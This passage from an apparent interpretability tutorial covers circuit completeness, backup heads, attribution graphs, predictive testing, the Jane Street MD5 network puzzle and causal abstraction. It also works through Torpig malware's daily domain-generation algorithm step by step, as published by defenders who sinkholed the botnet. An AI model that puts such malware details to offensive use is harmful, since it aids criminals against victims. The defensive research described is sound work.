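The circuit is complete if this is small for every possible K.

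Suppose heads A and B in another model work as the sample claim describes, with B relying on A's record. Head C can do the same copying as B but stays inactive unless B is missing. The whole network favors the right surname by 3.0 points, entirely because of these heads. A researcher proposes a circuit containing only A and B.

| Parts missing from both | Circuit (A and B) | Whole network | Incompleteness |
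|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows that the circuit is perfectly faithful, but only the row without B shows that it is also badly incomplete. If the researcher adds C, the circuit and the network give the same score whichever parts are missing.

Wang and colleagues found backup heads like C in GPT-2 small. They warn that such heads make it harder to find a complete mechanism, because silencing one component can activate a structure that does little in the intact model. If a researcher silences B and then studies C, the results describe the altered network rather than the one in normal use.

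Niels and Iván say that requiring a circuit to include every backup is a design decision, with arguments on both sides. It seems best to decide based on how the circuit will be used. The engineer looking into wrong surnames can probably ignore C as long as B is working, but the hospital needs to know about C because silencing B alone won't stop the copying.

### Leaving out what isn't needed

A circuit that included the whole network would pass every completeness test. Wang and colleagues therefore also require minimality, which means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each part, there must be some set of other parts whose removal makes that part matter:

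minimality score of a part = | score of the circuit without K − score of the circuit without K and the part |

Removing a part must change the score by a large amount after some set K of other parts has been removed. Head C passes this test in a circuit of A, B and C. Removing C from the full circuit doesn't change the score, but removing it after B lowers the score from 3.0 to 0.

Niels and Iván give an example in which the minimality test works badly. One component performs a task perfectly by itself. Two others always output −1 and +1, so they cancel out. Removing either of them ruins the answer, so a circuit with all three components passes the test. But removing both changes nothing, so the same circuit fails if a researcher treats the pair as a single component. Whether a circuit is minimal can therefore depend on how the researcher has divided up the network.

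In the same example, a circuit with the useful component and only the +1 gives the wrong answer, so it counts as incomplete. Deleting the +1 makes it complete. A researcher therefore can't tell from a poor completeness score whether to add parts or remove them.

### A simpler definition, and why searches miss backups

Testing every subset is also impractical, because a circuit of 26 heads has 2^26, or about 67 million, of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, subsets containing one kind of head, and subsets they built up one part at a time to maximize incompleteness. Their circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

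In the 2025 conference paper *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues take a simpler definition from earlier work. They count a circuit as complete if performance collapses when they remove the whole circuit from the network. This is the same as the usual test of whether a circuit is necessary. It avoids the problem of choosing which subsets to remove, since researchers only have to remove the whole circuit.

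However, the simpler test can miss a backup. Removing A and B from the network above gives a score of 0, because C also depends on A's record. The circuit of A and B therefore passes even though it omits C. A circuit of B alone would fail, since A and C can still do the task without B. Whether a circuit counts as "complete" therefore depends on which definition the researchers used.

Chen and colleagues also explain why search methods tend to leave backups out. They borrow terms from electronics for the ways in which several components can feed another:

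- In an AND gate, all of them must be present for it to work.
- In an OR gate, any one of them is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each contributes its own share.

Heads B and C form an OR gate. Many methods start with the intact network, disrupt one connection at a time, and discard those that make little difference. If such a method disrupts C first, nothing changes, so it discards C and then keeps B, which has become essential. If it disrupts B first, it discards B and keeps C. Both circuits are faithful, but each leaves out one of the heads.

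Researchers can also start with a disrupted network and restore one connection at a time. Restoring either member of an OR gate brings back the effect, so this method finds both. But it tends to miss members of AND gates, since restoring only one doesn't bring back the effect.

Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches and tested the combination on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing their circuits generally did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by the usual method. Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits, which makes sense if the usual method had been selecting between backups more or less at random. Nearly all the OR gates they found in the indirect-object circuit joined components with the same function.

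This is an improvement, but it doesn't cover every case. Chen and colleagues mention XOR gates, which respond when exactly one of two inputs is present. Combining the two searches can't identify these gates.

### The unexplained part of an attribution graph

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, include an entry for what they leave unexplained. Each graph describes how a model produced its output on one prompt. Researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs that expresses their output as a sum of features. They then run the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's answer.

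The substitute isn't exact, so the researchers add an error node wherever its output differs from the real MLP's. If an MLP adds 1.0 to the score of "Quill" and the features account for 0.7, the error node supplies the other 0.3. With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's answer exactly, but it doesn't show where the 0.3 came from.

Anthropic measures this remainder with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or from the words of the prompt, weighted by each node's importance. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the answer that never passes through an error node. The replacement score is usually lower because errors accumulate at each step. If features supply 80 percent of the input at each of three steps, 0.8^3, or 51 percent, of the influence avoids error nodes.

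When Anthropic's researchers used the substitute without error nodes, its output matched the original model's only about half the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that they gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is the researchers' own judgment and doesn't come from either score, but it is useful to know when reading their published examples, which come from the successes.

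These graphs also take the attention patterns as given, a large omission that the scores don't measure. A graph for the "Ada Quill" text could show information passing from "Quill" to the answer, but it couldn't explain why head B attended to "Quill" rather than "Moss". Even a graph with no error would leave out how the head finds the matching record, which is the central step in the claim about head B.

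## Predicting behavior on new inputs

People usually build an explanation from inputs already run through the model, so the explanation can be expected to fit those inputs. For example, a researcher who has watched head B on 900 news articles will describe it in a way that fits those articles. It is harder to predict correctly what the model will do with a new text.

The sample claim is that head B finds the record matching the repeated first name and copies the surname. If the text is "Ada Quill … Ada Moss … Ada", two records match, and the claim doesn't specify which surname the head copies. A researcher can add a rule, such as that the head copies from the later match, or state that the claim doesn't cover such texts. Either is better than running the model, seeing "Moss", and then deciding that this was what the claim predicted.

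### Writing the prediction down first

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must become masculine or feminine. In the model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el". The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case the model is only marking gender correctly. The researcher could distinguish these explanations by testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a male teacher, since both explanations fit any sentence about a male doctor.

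A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Before running anything, write down the inputs, the predicted outputs, and what will count as a failure.
2. List the rival accounts that fit the results so far, and choose inputs on which they disagree.
3. Add edge cases, such as the shortest and longest inputs and values on either side of a boundary.
4. Report every result, including the failures. If a failure leads to a change in the account, test the new account on new inputs.

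### Addresses that malware has yet to contact

Malware analysts have been making predictions of this sort for years. Because defenders can block any domain name written into a program, many families of malware use a domain-generation algorithm, which uses the date to compute new names for the operators' server. An analyst who recovers the algorithm from the binary can run it with next month's dates to predict which names the malware will generate.

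Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009), in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, did this with Torpig, a program that steals bank and credit card details. Each infected computer first computes a domain name for the week and tries it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If no server gives a valid answer, the computer does the same with a name for the day, then tries fixed names from a configuration file.

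Here is their reconstruction of the daily name, worked out for February 1, 2009:

- Combine the month (2) and the day (1) with a bitwise operation called exclusive or, which gives 3. Add the day, multiply by 8, and add the day and the year: (3 + 1) × 8 + 1 + 2009 = 2042.
- To get the first letter, add 448 (a number derived from the year), which makes 2490, and divide by 25. The remainder is 15. Counting from a = 0, this is "p". Similar sums give "e" and "j".
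- Double the day to get 2, which is "c".
- Insert the fixed letters "h" and "x", and add February's ending, "ebf". The result is "phejxcebf".

The next day's name is "ahjtxeebf". The algorithm also has an edge case that an analyst could easily miss. From the 24th to the 28th of each month, a different rule replaces the letter derived from the day with a digit, so the name for February 25 is "xhcrx6ebf". A reimplementation without that rule would give "xhcrxaebf". It would be wrong only on those five days, so testing it on the first three weeks of every month for ten years would reveal no mistakes.

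Stone-Gross and colleagues registered domain names that Torpig was going to contact and set up a server that answered as the operators' server would. They could do this because the operators had not registered all the weekly names in advance. Over ten days, more than 180,000 infected machines sent the researchers' server almost 70 gigabytes of data.

Registering a domain name is a good way to record a prediction, because the registration is dated and nobody can revise it afterwards. Computers the researchers had never touched then did what the reconstruction predicted. This is strong evidence for their account of the algorithm and the communication protocol, because the machines would have moved on to another name if the server's reply had been invalid. It provides hardly any evidence about the rest of Torpig, such as how it takes passwords from a browser.

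The same method works on a much larger scale. In March 2020, Microsoft's *New action to disrupt world's largest online criminal network* announced that the company had predicted over six million domain names that the Necurs spam network would generate in the next 25 months, and had passed them to domain registries for blocking. Microsoft called the prediction accurate, although the 25 months had only just begun. The forecast also assumes that nobody updates the malware, and *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2016) points out that malware authors can readily get around this kind of blocking.

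### The network that almost always outputs 0

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network as a puzzle and later described how a university student named Alex solved it. The network took a short text and output a number, which was 0 for "vegetable dog" and almost every other input. Solvers had the complete network, including roughly 2,500 linear layers, each of which adds a constant, called the bias, to its weighted sums. ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero, were between the linear layers.

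Alex first noticed that all the weights in the last layer were whole numbers. Training almost never produces that, so he could claim that somebody had designed the network by hand. He could then try to guess the designer's intentions, which he couldn't do with a trained network, but he didn't yet know what the network did.

The last layer took 48 numbers, in three groups of 16. The layer before it contained three copies of the same weights, with biases that differed by 1 from copy to copy. Alex worked out that these layers compare 16 bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255) with 16 stored values. For a byte v and a stored value x, they compute

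ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

If the stored value is 199, this gives:

| v | ReLU(v − 200) | ReLU(v − 199) | ReLU(v − 198) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 210 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 − 22 + 12 = 0 |

The total is 1 when the byte equals the stored value and 0 for every other whole number. The last layer adds the 16 totals and a bias of −15. Sixteen matches give 1, fifteen give 0, and fewer give a negative number, which counts as 0. Alex could therefore say with certainty what these two layers did for every possible set of 16 bytes, but not yet how the bytes depended on the text.

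A rival account, that the network always outputs 0, is short and would pass almost any random test. If the 16 bytes vary evenly from text to text, a random text matches all the stored values about once in 2^128 (3 × 10^38) tries, so a million random texts would have about 3 chances in 10^33 of exposing the mistake. Alex could already rule this account out, having learned from reading two layers that some set of bytes produces a 1.

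He spent hours trying to trace the rest by hand. Then he turned the network into a set of equations and used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them, to look for a text that produced a 1. It didn't finish, so he made the network smaller. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80 percent of the nodes only passed a number along. He merged those nodes with the ones that fed them, removed every ReLU that could never receive a negative number, and combined nodes that had identical inputs. This reduced roughly 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. He calculated the range of values each node could take, which was often just 0 to 1, and switched to a solver for true-or-false variables. That solver cut 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day and got no further.

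Alex's merging steps don't change the output for any text, so he could justifiably claim to have an exact equivalent of the network, about 27 times smaller. But he could predict its output only by running it, much as someone can translate the bank program instruction by instruction without learning that it concerns money. The solvers' failure suggested that the function was hard to reverse but didn't prove it, because a solution may exist even if a search never finishes.

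He then asked himself what a puzzle designer would use to defeat a solver, and thought of hash functions, which are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The layer widths supported the idea, since they rose and fell in a pattern that repeated 32 times, and ChatGPT told him that almost all common hash functions have 32 blocks of computation. But this was still only a promising guess. If ChatGPT was right, the pattern couldn't show which hash function the network computed, and people usually describe MD5, the hash from the md15 puzzle, as 64 operations.

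The next test was much stronger. Alex typed in a text, computed several common hashes of it with separate programs, and compared them with the values arriving at the final comparison. Only the MD5 hash matched. An unrelated function would match a 16-byte hash by luck about once in 2^128 tries, so even one match is convincing, as with the Blowfish comparison. He could claim that the network computed MD5 for the texts he had tried and, very probably, for others like them, but he had no proof that it always did.

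Alex found that the match failed for texts longer than 32 characters. MD5 scrambles the length of the text in bits along with the text itself, and a 48-character text has 384 bits. One byte can hold at most 255, so the correct encoding has 128 in the first byte and 1 in the second (128 + 1 × 256 = 384). The network put all 384 in the first byte, then split it into eight binary digits. The upper seven can account for only 254, so the last digit was left with 130 when it should be 0 or 1.

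How often "it computes MD5" fails depends on how someone picks the texts. The network accepts up to 55 characters. A tester who types short phrases will never see a failure. One who picks a length from 1 to 55 at random will see a failure in about 42 percent of trials, because 23 of the 55 lengths are above 32. And one who picks at random from all possible strings will see almost nothing but failures, because nearly all possible strings are close to the full length. (Jane Street describes the fault as starting above 32 characters in one place and at 256 bits, which is exactly 32 characters, in another. A careful tester would try 31, 32 and 33.)

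Alex spent two days on the fault. He had Google's Gemini write a version of MD5, matched the network's neurons to the variables in that code, and traced long texts through both until the two diverged. He could then write a modified MD5 that went wrong in the same way as the network, which let him predict the network's output for long texts too. When he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that the fault was unintentional, so his account of the network was more accurate than its designers' own.

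None of this reversed the hash, but solving the puzzle didn't require that. The stored values were the hash of the answer, and hints in the puzzle suggested that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words without success, but a longer list worked. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) gives the answer as "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, and confirms that the network outputs 1 for it.

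That one text refutes the prediction "always 0". The same write-up calls it the only input that passes, but nobody has shown this, and it is almost certainly false. There are about 2 × 10^61 strings of up to 31 printable characters and only 3 × 10^38 possible hashes, so if the hashes are evenly spread, roughly 6 × 10^22 of those strings should pass.

### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a prediction fails on a fraction p of inputs, and we test it on n inputs drawn at random. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So if all n tests pass, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

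A thousand passes therefore allow a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent. A service that handles a million requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still have a 5 percent chance of passing that test. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million passes without a failure. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the limit from 0.3 to about 0.47 percent.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs that matter. Researchers often make 1,000 prompts by putting 100 names into each of 10 sentence patterns. If failures depend on the pattern, they have effectively run only 10 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26 percent (3/n gives 30 percent, which is a little too high because n is small). The rule also can't help against a trigger that somebody has deliberately made rare. Mechanistic estimates, which are deduced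 from the weights, are one attempt to learn what sampling can't show.

Inputs chosen to separate rival accounts can refute a wrong account much sooner than random inputs can, but they don't give a failure rate because they aren't a random sample. For Alex's network, one 40-character text tests the rival accounts better than any number of short phrases.

### Scoring a description by simulation

Researchers score explanations of a trained network by how well someone can use them to predict the network's behavior, because nobody can compute the right answer with a separate program the way Alex did with MD5. For a single neuron or feature, they often use simulation. A person or a language model reads texts that activate it and writes a short description. A second model uses only that description to predict how strongly it will respond to each token of new texts. The score is typically the correlation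 between the predicted and actual activations.

The choice of new texts can make a description look more accurate than it is. Suppose a neuron responds only to the names of antibiotics, but the description is "medical terms". The test set has 100 tokens that activate the neuron and 100 random ones. If 2 percent of ordinary tokens are medical terms, the description correctly predicts all 100 activations and falsely predicts two more among the random tokens, for a correlation of 0.98. In ordinary text, the neuron might respond to one token in 10,000. A million tokens would then contain 100 real responses and about 20,000 false predictions, and the correlation would be 0.07. Including a few other medical terms in the test set, such as "fracture" and "insulin", would have revealed the mistake.

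Scores also need a baseline. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people predict a model's behavior correctly with an explanation than without one. If people are right 92 percent of the time with it and 90 percent without it, the explanation adds 2 percentage points. The explanation "always 0" gives nearly perfect predictions but is worthless by this measure, because anyone who has seen a few outputs would guess 0 without it.

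A baseline is even more necessary with verbalizers, language models trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. Barez and colleagues report that existing verbalizers often seem to reconstruct the text the other model was reading and work out the answer from that. A verbalizer that recovers a request for bomb-making instructions can predict a refusal without finding anything in the activations about refusing. A fairer test would compare activations from two versions of a model that read the same text, where only one version refuses.

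Averages can hide failures too. Barez and colleagues also suggest a consistency score for an explanation's effect across paraphrases, equal to the square of the average effect divided by the average of the squared effects. If silencing two heads removes 2.5 points on three wordings and nothing on a fourth, the score is 0.75, which sounds fairly consistent even though the claim is false for one wording in four.

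### Forecasting what an edit will do

A mechanism can also suggest where a model will go wrong. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate the number of characters in the current line, the line width, and whether the next word will fit. Some attention heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one.

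The researchers found that in git diffs, which list changes to code, these heads sometimes attend to the marker "@@" instead, perhaps because a line of code effectively starts there. This suggested that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the model's line breaks, even if the line stayed the same length. The researchers tested this on a prompt where the model gave a line break a probability of 79 percent. With "@@" inserted, the heads attended partly to it, and the model no longer predicted a line break.

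To test whether any odd characters would have disrupted the model's prediction, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break, but a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. Only a few pairs disrupted the prediction substantially. Most of these came from code, such as ">>" and "}}", and many also drew the heads' attention away from the line breaks.

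This is one of the better predictive tests of an explanation of a large model, mainly because it compared 180 pairs. If the researchers had predicted only that the probability would fall, almost any insertion would have confirmed it. But they named only one pair, "@@", beforehand, and they compared the pairs on a single prompt.

They also leave open how the model works out the width of the lines. It might use the longest line so far or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. When all the lines are 40 characters long, both accounts predict a break near 40. But if the lines so far have 60, 40, 40 and 40 characters, the first account predicts a break near 60. The second predicts one near 42 if each new line counts for half of the average (60, then 50, 45 and 42.5). This experiment would be easy to run, and the result is unlikely to fit both accounts.

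### Prompts of another form

Most circuits are found using prompts built from a few templates, so they may not work when the wording changes. Lee and colleagues describe a feature that was associated with refusal in chat conversations but failed to generalize to ordinary web text. An intervention based on such a feature may have no effect, or a different one, on another kind of text.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results by testing instead whether a mechanism found on familiar prompts could predict which unfamiliar prompts a model would get wrong. On the indirect-object task, one of their five, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 98 percent of the original sentences, 83 percent after a change of language, and 71 percent after rephrasing.

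In their account of this task, the model works out a position, first or second, and then outputs the name in that position. To predict whether the model would answer a new sentence correctly, they copied the part of the activation that holds the position into the model's runs on familiar sentences. They predicted a correct answer if the model then chose the names in the matching position. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

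| Method | Original sentences | After a change of language |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the position | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| A classifier trained on the prompt's last token | 0.822 | 0.607 |

The model's confidence would have seemed nearly as good in a test on only the original sentences. Across all five tasks, the copying method did best on 8 of 10 altered sets of prompts. Its advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On the original prompts from MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it scored 0.785, slightly worse than the model's confidence at 0.810.

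The method also needs the model's activations on the new sentence. It can be used to detect that an answer is probably wrong, but not to predict the answer from a description of the circuit alone. Strong effects in patching experiments didn't guarantee good predictions either. Some early-layer activations had strong effects when Huang and colleagues swapped them between prompts, but they were poor predictors of whether the answer would be right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes wrong later.

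In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested predictions about 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of parentheses. A model could classify all the training data correctly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or that the parentheses were properly nested. The researchers then tested the models on strings with equal numbers but improper nesting, where the two rules give different answers.

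| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Starts with an opening parenthesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `((()` | No | No | Yes |
| `())(` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `))((` | Yes | No | No |

The models were trained only on strings like those in the first two rows. All of them were at least 99 percent accurate on such strings, and testing them on more of these could not have shown which rule each had learned. On the new strings, the models fell into groups, including an unanticipated group of eighteen that judged these strings by the first parenthesis alone. Those eighteen couldn't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted many that they correctly rejected. So a list of rival accounts can be incomplete even for a task this simple.

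Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention patterns on familiar strings. They looked for heads that distinguish positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones so far, because a model needs this information to check nesting. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96 percent went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. Of the two- and three-layer models that rejected most of these strings, 68 percent had such a head.

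A baseline that used only a model's size and training settings predicted the model's rule better than the heads did, scoring 0.95 compared with 0.85 on the same kind of scale as Huang and colleagues' methods. But for combinations of settings that the predictor had not seen before, the heads scored 0.73 and the baseline scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

The effect of ablation on familiar strings poorly predicted its effect on new ones. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, but behavior on new strings often changed substantially. The two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24. An ablation test on familiar prompts could therefore lead a researcher to dismiss a part that the model depends on for other inputs.

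Li and colleagues argue that a good prediction is valuable even if the explanation behind it gets the causes wrong, and their results include such a case. On the new strings, some heads attended to the positions where nesting had not yet failed. Models with these heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule, so the heads were useful for prediction. But flattening the attention in those models made them follow the rule more closely. An engineer who removed the heads to weaken the rule would probably have strengthened it.

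## Ruling out rival explanations

Two rival explanations can both pass every test so far. In the causal scrubbing example, "part A compares the number with 3" and "part A reads the third binary digit" got the same score on every run because the test numbers stopped at 7. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data of the available kind couldn't determine its value. Interpretability researchers use the same word when several explanations of a network pass the same tests equally well.

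### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for an almost exhaustive search of the candidate explanations. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

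| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate values, so looking inside the network ought to reveal which one it uses.

Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible circuit in the network in isolation. Eighty-five of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed, layer by layer, every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activity. A circuit had about 536 complete interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all.

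A single neuron can fit several logic gates, depending on which activations the researcher counts as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 1.2 when both are. It computes OR (at least one input is 1) if the cutoff is 0.25, and AND (both are) if the cutoff is 0.85. The gates assigned to later neurons have to be consistent with that choice, but hundreds of combinations still remained.

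The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates.

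These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because they treat the same algorithm in two places as two explanations and because XOR has only four input combinations on which a wrong explanation could fail. A language model has far more inputs on which to test an explanation, but also far more parts from which to build rival ones. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

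### Matching a network to an algorithm

The search for groups of neurons that behave like an algorithm's steps relies on a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability that would help researchers avoid "just-so" stories.

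Researchers test this with interchange interventions. Suppose someone claims that a model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by carrying a 1 when the last digits sum to 10 or more.

1. Run the model on 38 + 45. The last digits sum to 13, so there is a carry, and the answer is 83.
2. Run it on 21 + 13, which has no carry.
3. Copy the activity that supposedly represents the carry from the second run into the first.
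4. Check whether the model now answers 73, as the algorithm would without the carry.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of activation swaps that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. This is activation patching with a stricter standard, since the algorithm predicts the exact output of every swap.

A network rarely stores a variable in a dedicated set of neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, which is a reversible transformation of the activations. They then swap some of the transformed numbers and reverse the transformation. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer. The map is usually a rotation because researchers assume that networks represent variables as directions.

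Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative without that restriction. If the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer.

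A flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the sum 38 + 45 from the activations and label them "carry". After the swap changes that label to "no carry", the map can produce any activations that make the network answer 73. The network need not compute a carry for this to work, because the map computes it.

Sutter and Minder's team also trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. The maps reached 100 percent accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only once the largest model was fully trained.

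In practice, though, the maps had limits. Accuracy for one algorithm, which begins by copying the first input, stayed at about 50 percent in a small network whatever map the researchers tried. Accuracy on the indirect-object task was also low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that it matters less than it seems. In a minimal sense, the network does implement all those algorithms, since each map gives someone a way to control it. But few of them explain much, because a good explanation should also predict behavior in new situations. If we say a child can judge whether two shapes or two faces match because the child has a general notion of sameness, we would expect the child to judge whether two arrows match too. By that standard, a map that fails on new names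 explains little. Huang and colleagues' mechanisms, found with linear maps, did better, since they helped predict which reworded prompts a model would get wrong.

A simpler reply is to allow only linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't enough either. Suppose a model has one direction that records whether a sentence's subject is male (−1) or female (+1), and a separate direction that controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". "The man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5), since both take "is". If we change only the position of "the man" along the diagonal between the two directions, to match that of "the woman", it moves to (0, 0.5) and the model writes "the man are". A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural.

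*Parasite Features* calls such a false match a parasite feature. The paper produces this one in a real model, then reports what appears to be another in a variable that researchers had taken seriously, the carry in Llama-3.1 8B. Rotations alone could not locate the carry, but the swaps worked after adding a linear transformation of just two of the rotated coordinates. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly needed them, although other parts may have compensated. The same information could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, which is hard to reconcile with its being a carry.

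Comparing the two false matches with a real feature suggests checking whether ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces the corresponding output. When a model really uses a subject's number to choose the verb, for example, ordinary singular subjects already lie in the region that produces singular verbs. In the false matches, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

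*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

### The clock and the pizza

Two rival explanations can also both be right, each about a different network. In the best-known case, researchers worked out in detail one method that small networks learned for modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that similar networks can use another.

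Both methods place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150.

- The "clock" method adds the angles, which gives 240 degrees, or 8.
- The "pizza" method finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which is inside the circle at 120 degrees. It then doubles that angle, which also gives 240.

The point halfway between two numbers on the circle moves toward the center as the numbers get farther apart. If the circle has a radius of 1, the point is 0.87 from the center for 3 and 5 but only 0.26 for 3 and 8. For 3 and 9 it is at the center, which has no angle. The pizza networks compensated for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers on nearly opposite sides of one circle were closer together on another.

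Both types of network answered almost every sum correctly, so accuracy couldn't distinguish them. But a network using the pizza method should favor the right answer less strongly when the two numbers are far apart on its circles, while one using the clock method should not show this pattern. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the clock method, and those whose attention was fixed to be uniform tended to use the pizza method.

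### The same training with another random start

Even networks with the same architecture and training data can differ. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether a string of digits contained an odd number of 1s. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of units that carried the answer in each network. A group qualified if swapping its activity between two runs changed the output as predicted more than 90 percent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

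They did the same for attention heads on the indirect-object task. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random starting weights, needed two each. (Wang and colleagues' circuit had 26 heads, but it had to do the task with all other heads ablated. Here the rest of the model kept running.)

In each of those five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed. So a narrow enough question can have a unique answer within one network. But an auditor who has identified the pair in one model should repeat the search before relying on that pair in a retrained copy.

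Evidence from other models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits with different structures but the same function in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied three families of language models and tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical study would report. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

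The number of rivals also depends on how much error the researcher will accept, so a claim that a circuit is unique means little unless it states the tolerance. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, examined a simulation of the nerve circuit that a fly uses to walk. With an error tolerance of 0.05, the published circuit of 148 neurons was the only one of its size they could certify. At 0.10, other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also passed.

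### Statistical tests of a circuit

A statistical test can't list the rivals, but it can reject a circuit that falls short of an ideal one. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the whole model should each outperform the other on about half the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the whole model does on it.
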